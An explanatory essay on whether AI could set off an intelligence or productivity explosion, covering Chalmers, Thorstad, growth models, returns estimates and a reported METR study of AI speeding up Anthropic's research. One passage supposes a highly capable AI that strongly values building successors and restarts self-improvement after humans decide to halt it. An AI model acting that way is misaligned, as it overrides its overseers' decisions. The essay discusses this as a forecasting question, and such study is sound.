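Chalmers calls the claim that design ability keeps pace with intelligence the proportionality thesis, and says that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. For example, a 10 percent improvement might allow only a 5 percent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each generation would be better than the last, but even infinitely many would add only about 21 percent in total.

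Chalmers answers this mainly with an intuition and an example. He expects a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities to cause breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 percent. He says the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. His fallback is that even if intelligence rises only a little, a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

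Thorstad concentrates on Turing's case. He says it is a single data point from the very start of computing, before anybody had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the gains will stay large through a long series of improvements. It also isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that the machines he designed could design anything themselves. These objections defeat the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false.

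Thorstad uses evidence from other fields to argue that research gets harder as it progresses. He compares it to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chips kept improving at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

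He concludes that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". He is arguing against a strong version, in which growth stays exponential or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In the working paper behind the article (Thorstad 2022), he called the growth assumptions "implausible", and in the published version he calls them "undersupported". The later word is easier to defend, because evidence that research gets harder shows that something counteracts the loop, but not which effect is stronger.

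### The research equation

Recent work tries to settle that with a model. The economist Charles Jones introduced its central equation in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β is above zero and represents Thorstad's fishing-out effect. The larger β is, the faster the remaining ideas get harder to find. If L is fixed, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential and there is no explosion.

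AI changes this because software can supply the researchers. Let A now measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and let C be the computing power available to run them. If AI can do research as well as people can, then the amount of research labour is

L = CA

Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation, as Ord does, gives

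dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the growth equation from the previous section with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.6, or 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Overall, the growth rate rises by about 7 percent, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Here r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. If β is 0.7 instead, harder ideas divide the growth rate by 1.62, which more than offsets the gain from the extra researchers. The growth rate then falls by about 7 percent with each doubling. In this case, r is 0.86 and p is 0.9.

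If both cases start at A = 1 with growth of 50 percent a year, they develop as follows:

| Year | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.7 (r = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 15 | 1.05 million | 269 |
| 20 | infinite | 1,024 |

Both columns have diminishing returns. Nobody in this debate denies that ideas get harder to find, but that alone doesn't determine whether there is an explosion. Even the case without an explosion, where r is below 1, has a thousandfold improvement in twenty years, which would still bring very large changes.

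The equation shows how bold some earlier claims were. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled an AI system's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. He assumed that effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and that recalcitrance *falls* in inverse proportion to it. That gives p = 2, and intelligence in his model reaches infinity in 18 months. In Jones's equation, p = 2 requires λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. Bostrom based his assumption about recalcitrance on Moore's law, which he understood to have been sustained by roughly constant effort. As Thorstad points out, that effort had grown enormously.

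Authors use the letter r for different things. In Ord's paper, r is the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is called p here. Most of the other work uses r for the ratio λ/β. Both have their threshold at 1, so it is easy to confuse them without noticing. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the exponent is 1.4. If growth starts at 50 percent a year, an exponent of 1.4 leads to a singularity after five years, and an exponent of 3 after one. The ratio alone also does not determine the speed. In the first example, halving both λ and β leaves the ratio at 1.2 but moves the singularity from year 20 to year 40.

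### Estimates of the returns ratio

In principle r is easy to measure. If research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates, r is the number of times technology doubled for each doubling of research effort.

Thorstad's own evidence puts chips far above this threshold. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. The ratio is therefore about 5, even though chips are a standard example of research getting harder. A steep fall in research productivity is thus compatible with r well above 1. This doesn't predict an explosion in chips, since new ones have to wait for factories.

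A fast loop depends on software, which needs no factories. If AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from the record of algorithmic progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2. Other estimates come from a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The economist Karthik Tadepalli collects the estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

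| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also describe past returns. Davidson and Houlden assume that returns get worse as software approaches its maximum possible efficiency, so an explosion that begins with r above 1 would slow down later. The computing power available to researchers also grew over the period the estimates cover. If that growth contributed to the software progress, the estimates attribute too much of the progress to researchers.

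### An explosion of labour

The model contains no measure of intelligence. Ord points out that A in the equation is efficiency, so the number of AI researchers grows explosively while each is no better than before. He calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. This avoids Thorstad's question about what it means to be 33 million times more intelligent, because copies can be counted. Ord thinks the model works as a lower bound, since AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more productive. But the model does not represent Good's original idea, in which each machine is cleverer than its designer.

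However, more researchers can't always replace better ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI system.

He therefore splits AI research into many tasks. At any time AI can do some share of them, which he calls capability, and only people can do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Both improve with the level of technology. When A rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. An explosion then requires two conditions:

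λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. When σ is below 1, as Tadepalli assumes, the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and each can become a bottleneck.

If η is 1, the efficiency condition is still r > 1, but the capability condition is new and comes from the human share of the work. However many AI researchers there are, total research can't exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is now the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, automating half the tasks increases research at most sixfold, and automating 90 percent increases it at most about 370-fold. If the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, automating 90 percent allows only a tenfold increase. Thorstad describes the same limit when he argues that an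 algorithm with nine-tenths of its steps made instantaneous runs at most ten times faster, and he says that a single bottleneck like this is enough to slow an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, the bottleneck doesn't have to slow an explosion, because the limit keeps rising as AI takes over more tasks, and the outcome depends on how fast it rises.

With the extra condition, the earlier example (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5) explodes only if μ is above about 0.33, which means that each doubling of A has to remove at least a fifth of the tasks still left to people. If each doubling removes only an eighth, there is no explosion, although r is still 1.2. Rapid progress in capability can't make up for slow progress in efficiency either. When AI can do more kinds of task on the same chips, the same total supply of AI labour is divided among more tasks.

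Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff. He estimates that AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The ratio for capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. He uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power. The ratio for capability is 3.45.

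All of these inputs are uncertain, so he drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Capability alone was sufficient in another 37 percent, efficiency alone in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. He says that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. Researchers also know the least about efficiency, and the published estimates he combines range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year.

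The calculation depends on some strong assumptions. It matches efficiency data from April 2024 to November 2025 with staff growth measured largely since late 2022. It treats the lengths of tasks in METR's tests as a guide to all AI research. The model assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens once AI does them all. It would also treat an AI system that chose research directions better than any human as only a more efficient one. Tadepalli's model therefore still isn't quite a model of Good's explosion, but it removes the assumption that enough weak researchers can do anything a strong one can.

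### Forces outside the loop

Even if every generation of AI systems can build a better one, it may not do so. Chalmers thinks this is the most likely way for the argument to fail. War or an accident could end technological progress. People could decide against building more capable systems, or governments could forbid it. Systems more intelligent than people might refuse to create successors, because their designers made them reluctant or they saw no advantage in being replaced.

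Chalmers doubts that prevention would last indefinitely. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop the technology, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. One highly capable system that strongly valued building its successors might be enough to restart the process. But Chalmers notes that other systems of similar ability, if they already existed, might be able to restrain it.

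Physical resources are another limit. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, that heat limits how much energy a circuit can take, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers thinks foreseeable energy supplies would be enough for many generations of machines. They disagree less than they seem to, because Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes a little beyond current knowledge, and his objections grow stronger with each further order of magnitude. A software explosion also postpones the need for new factories, because its gains come from existing chips.

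### Scarce computing for experiments

The number of existing chips may limit a software explosion, though. AI researchers find better algorithms partly by training models to see what works, which takes a great deal of computing power. A million AI researchers with no chips to run experiments on might achieve very little. The research organisation Forethought, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), counts this among the strongest objections to a software explosion.

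A small change to the equation can remove the explosion. Suppose research output depends on K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. If K is fixed, the exponent on AI labour falls to a third of its former value, and p falls to 1 + λ/3 − β. An explosion then requires λ/β to be above 3 instead of above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p drops from 1.1 to 0.7, and the singularity in year 20 no longer occurs.

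An automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article gives figures for a calculation of this kind. The growth rates are about 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for research staff and 1.1 for software. If staff did all the work, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, total input grew at 1.15, and λ/β is about 0.96. AI labour accounts for only the remaining third, so the effective ratio is about 0.3. The same data can therefore support an explosion or rule it out, depending on how much of past progress came from research staff rather than computing power.

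The weights of one-third and two-thirds also assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between computing power and labour. If it is below 1, additional researchers eventually add almost nothing, and a fixed stock of chips prevents an explosion whatever r is. If it is above 1, very abundant labour can replace experiments, and the condition returns to r > 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from inputs that must be used in fixed proportions to inputs that substitute easily for each other, so the elasticity could be below or above 1. Tadepalli's own model leaves out experimental computing, so his 49 percent estimate does not include this bottleneck.

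Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. If doubling A also doubles the number of useful experiments the same chips can run, both inputs grow with A, and the exponent returns to 1 + λ − β. This answers the objection for experiments that researchers can do on small models. The reply fails if the only informative experiments use as much computing power as training the newest model, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those.

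Eth and Davidson also consider that training a new system from scratch takes months, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. They expect that efficiency gains could progressively shorten training runs, and they conclude that both problems have possible workarounds. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. Past data can't easily separate the contribution of researchers from that of chips, because AI companies increased both at once. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, including one that would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare their progress.

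## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Most estimates of the loop's strength come from public data on years when AI did little of the research. By 2026, AI was doing a good deal of it. That year METR, the organisation behind the time horizon measure, got access to the internal records of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, but that people still directed the work.

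### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests of AI systems into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the findings quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the blog thezvi.

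METR also used training records, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Overall, it thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though METR calls this number uncertain. The 80 percent applies only to the extra speed. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI adds about 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times the old one, AI adds about 0.24 times the old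 pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which would mean AI's share has grown since then.

AI helps AI research mostly as an assistant. CNA reports that METR thinks AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training entirely on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make that harder to argue, and they raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic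 had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Outsiders can't test those models, so they can't check the best evidence on whether progress jumped once or has lastingly changed pace.

Readers can't check much of METR's evidence. Its full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential and cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that material was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary research paper. METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could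 give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises some limits that METR lists for its own measurement. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. This problem can be large. METR had found in March that about half of the AI-written code that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

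Anthropic's own estimate in August had been lower. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said in its risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its models scored too high on its most concrete tests for them to register further gains. METR read the public and private versions of that report and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The two estimates compare different things, since METR's factor of 2 is relative to an earlier period and includes causes other than AI. After METR's report, McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the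 coming weeks".

### Staff reports of twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, where users of its most capable internal model said that on average it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

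To estimate how much AI speeds up their work, employees have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. People are not very good at this. In 2025, a METR trial found that AI slowed down experienced open-source programmers, and METR later warned that programmers' own estimates of their speed-up "can be quite unreliable".

Better experiments have become harder to run. METR (2026) paid 57 developers, 10 of them from its first study, $50 an hour to take part in a follow-up, but the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. The real speed-up for them could be much higher than METR measured. Unlike the polls, which overstate the gain from AI, the trials may therefore understate it.

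Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, the company's gain could be much smaller. If AI makes half of someone's job 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, a week's work takes 54 percent of a week, which is a speed-up of 1.85. If labour accounts for only a third of research output, as in the earlier example of scarce computing power, 12 times as much labour raises output only 2.3-fold.

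METR had previously criticised an Anthropic staff survey that pointed the other way. Anthropic had used that survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that the risk from automated research was low. In its May review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and said that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Workers elsewhere report smaller gains. METR's *Featured Research* page describes a survey of 349 technical workers in which the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. METR gives reasons to doubt even these gains.

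The trend in the reports may be more useful than any single figure. Anthropic staff reported about a 4-fold gain with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and the later polls imply about 6-fold and then 12-fold. If employees always exaggerate by the same factor, the threefold rise is real. But the first figure comes from a survey that Anthropic published with the model and the later ones come from Slack polls, so the amount of exaggeration may well have changed.

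### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research is done by AI. Its R&D Automation Index grades each kind of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26 percent of the measured work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent involved AI at least as a collaborator, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring automation of research and that having AI grade work done by AI carries a risk.

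The share of research work done by AI can't easily be converted into a speedup. If AI did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also speeds up work that people lead, and the index doesn't measure by how much. The index could also double while the pace of research barely changed, if the newly automated tasks hadn't been delaying research.

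Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, so the increase must be less than 8-fold, but every model he tried gave an increase of more than 2-fold. He assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, the real gain is smaller. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

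*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several figures on AI's research judgement and on companies' spending on AI. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview did better in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds the help worth paying for, but the company didn't publish the starting share, so the current share could still be small.

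All these metrics have risen quickly, but none of them measures how much sooner the next model arrives or how much better it is. METR's study is valuable mainly because it starts with the models' results and works back to the cause.

### Faster progress without a loop

AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that technique, and a new technique can speed up progress for a while even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

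Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several explanations for the jump in early 2026. One was that Mythos was a larger model. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company that increases model size that much at once gets future capabilities early, but it can't keep increasing size at that rate. Another explanation was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about three times as productive. Todd found the larger model more plausible than this feedback loop, but he couldn't rule out either.

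METR's study weakens the first explanation, because METR saw Anthropic's training records and found no faster growth in training compute. METR also had results from models released after Mythos, which kept improving at the higher rate. The case for AI as the main cause is fairly good, but it depends partly on ruling out other explanations, and Anthropic removed much of the detail that would show how thoroughly they were ruled out.

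### Why twice as fast is not yet an explosion

Because ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace. The pace of research can therefore double for very different reasons, which lead to very different futures.

The mildest case is a one-off speed-up. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a laboratory's research effort and the efficiency of its algorithms both triple every year. Then the laboratory gets an AI assistant that doubles the effect of everyone's work but never improves. The algorithms at first improve at twice the old pace, but the easier discoveries run out sooner, so the pace falls to 1.2 times the old one after one year and 1.06 times after two. The algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been, but they no longer improve any faster than before.

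A speed-up that keeps rising can sustain faster progress. In the same example, keeping progress at double the old pace would require effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If staff and chips still supply threefold growth, AI's contribution has to triple every year as well. This is one way that very large gains for individual researchers could produce only a modest gain overall. AI might multiply a laboratory's research effort by 12 while progress only doubled, because in the long run the pace depends on how fast effort grows, not on how large it is.

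But AI may get better at research only because the company keeps buying chips and hiring people. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when progress would keep speeding up even if the company stopped buying chips and hiring. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which Ord showed is a stricter condition.

METR's finding doesn't meet the definition of a self-sustaining loop. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute could still have been growing. The doubled pace was measured at a company that was still adding resources, so it doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped adding them.

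Suppose new chips or new staff raise AI capability by one point, and the better AI then produces research that raises capability by another half a point. That half-point produces a quarter of a point, and so on, for a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 points. A loop strength of 0.5 therefore eventually doubles the effect of every outside improvement, and long-run progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop. In general, a loop of strength s, where s is below 1, multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − s).

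| Loop strength | Long-run pace while outside resources keep growing | Pace after they stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 times | dies away |
| 0.5 | 2 times | dies away |
| 0.67 | 3 times | dies away |
| 0.9 | 10 times | dies away |
| 1 | keeps rising | constant |
| 1.2 | keeps rising | keeps rising |

A permanent doubling of the pace therefore needs a loop only half as strong as a self-sustaining one. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to loop strengths of about 0.23 to 0.67, if the whole speed-up comes from the loop and the pace has settled. The second condition is doubtful. A loop with a strength of 1.2 would also reach a doubled pace while still accelerating, and a single measurement at that moment could not distinguish it from a loop that had settled there. Later measurements could, by showing whether the pace keeps rising, especially while chips and staff grow no faster than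 before.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the loop strength in September, from public data. Tom Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, work at METR, but the paper came out seven weeks before METR's report and doesn't use its results. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research**, or how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
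- **The response of capability to efficiency.** They assume that better algorithms help as much as more training compute does. On the ECI, which rises by a fixed number of points each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, this gives 6.5.
- **The response of research effort to capability**, or how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by one ECI point. They had almost no direct evidence for this number.

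The loop sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. If the first two are 1 and 6.5, the third has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If engineers became 4 times as productive over that span, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have added about 9 percent. The strength of the feedback loop would then be about 0.56, which is too weak for the loop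 to sustain itself but would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast. This is close to what METR later found inside the company. The agreement is partly luck, because Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only engineers' work, not all the effort that goes into research.

The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The paper lists other published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, some as high as tenfold a year. Using tenfold and keeping the other inputs the same would lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The threshold would rise again if research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's heavy use of coding agents suggests.

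The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. The staff polls that METR saw would fit this, though METR considers them very weak evidence. Taken at face value, the doubling in the polls from Mythos 5 to the newest internal model would pass the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher.

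The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. The effect on the loop depends on how much harder. If this cut the return to research from 1 to 0.5, each ECI point would have to add about 31 percent to research effort.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies about 1.8 times. If Naam's figure is read as a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the loop would speed up long-run progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25, which is below METR's range. Naam wrote before METR published and may not have meant strength in exactly this sense. Still, METR's report makes a loop that weak harder to defend, unless the index exaggerates progress or METR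 credits AI with too much of it.

### Whether the speed-up will last

A loop strong enough to sustain itself this year might not be next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two processes each take half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Progress looks very fast for a time, but it stops once that process needs almost no computing power, which only halves the total. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

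They think the biggest gains will come in work whose results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing new model designs takes far more resources. If AI mostly improves the first kind of work, the loop could accelerate progress in mathematics and programming while doing little for the less well-defined abilities that AI also lacks. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it would measure most of the gains but few of the remaining weaknesses.

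The calculation of the 15 percent threshold treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, so it leaves out another way that chips could hold back the loop. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that many new algorithms help mainly when the model is very large. In an extreme version, capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. But laboratories may be finding algorithms of this kind because they have been building ever larger models. If so, researchers with fewer chips might look for different ones.

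METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its view several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in its current one. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found evidence that progress could continue or only failed to find an obstacle.

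The most useful missing number is the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to running AI, and how quickly that share is growing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. If a laboratory spends its money well, the share it spends on each input indicates how much that input adds to research, so this number would help to estimate the weakest part of their calculation without relying on self-reported productivity. Anthropic gave METR its record of spending on AI agents over time, so at least one company already has much of the data.

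## What a productivity explosion is and how it differs

A productivity explosion would require AI to take on a large share of paid work, in hospitals and on building sites as well as in software companies. A self-sustaining loop inside an AI laboratory would not by itself make anyone outside the laboratory more productive. The term "productivity explosion" isn't standard in economics. The nearest equivalent in recent research is probably "explosive productivity growth", which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) uses for what the highest forecasts assume. Economists more often write of explosive growth, a growth explosion or an economic singularity, which describe output rather than productivity.

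Output growth and labour productivity growth usually differ little. If people work the same number of hours and output grows by 20 percent a year, labour productivity also grows by 20 percent a year. Total factor productivity leaves out the effect of extra equipment, so it might hardly change if a country doubled its output by building more robots of last year's design. The working definition of a productivity explosion, a lasting rise in productivity growth to several times its historical rate, is therefore best read as a claim about labour productivity.

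### Three claims under one name

Someone who predicts that AI will make productivity explode might have in mind a one-off gain or a permanently higher growth rate, but also a third possibility, in which growth itself keeps speeding up. Each economy in this table starts with an output of 100:

| Output after | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI, 2 percent growth | 122 | 149 | 181 | 221 | 269 |
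| AI doubles output over ten years, then growth returns to 2 percent | 244 | 297 | 362 | 442 | 538 |
| Growth jumps to 6 percent and stays there | 179 | 321 | 574 | 1,029 | 1,842 |
| Growth starts at 2 percent and doubles every decade | 122 | 180 | 390 | 1,719 | 27,599 |

For the first ten years, the economy with the one-off gain looks the most explosive, growing at 9.3 percent a year, but then the boom ends. The economy whose growth keeps speeding up looks exactly like an economy without AI throughout that decade, and it takes more than thirty years to overtake the one that grows at a steady 6 percent.

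The one-off doubling would be one of the largest economic events in history, but it doesn't meet the working definition because its fast growth doesn't last. Steady growth at 6 percent does meet the definition, and so does accelerating growth once the rate is high enough. A lasting rise from 2 percent to 3 percent would be very valuable, but "explosion" would be too strong a word for it.

The kind of invention AI is partly determines which of these it is likely to bring. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) point out that the boost some innovations give to productivity growth fades once everyone who wants them has them. They expect longer-lasting effects from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and from inventions that improve the process of inventing.

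Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, divide the possible effects on growth into finer categories. AI could lower the growth rate, or raise it permanently, as the Industrial Revolution did when global growth went from near zero to over 2 percent a year. It could also cause one of two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. The last row of the table would be an example if it continued forever. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. They say that basic physics rules out a Type II explosion, but it also rules out eternal exponential growth. Any of these paths could describe a real economy only until a resource such as land or energy ran short.

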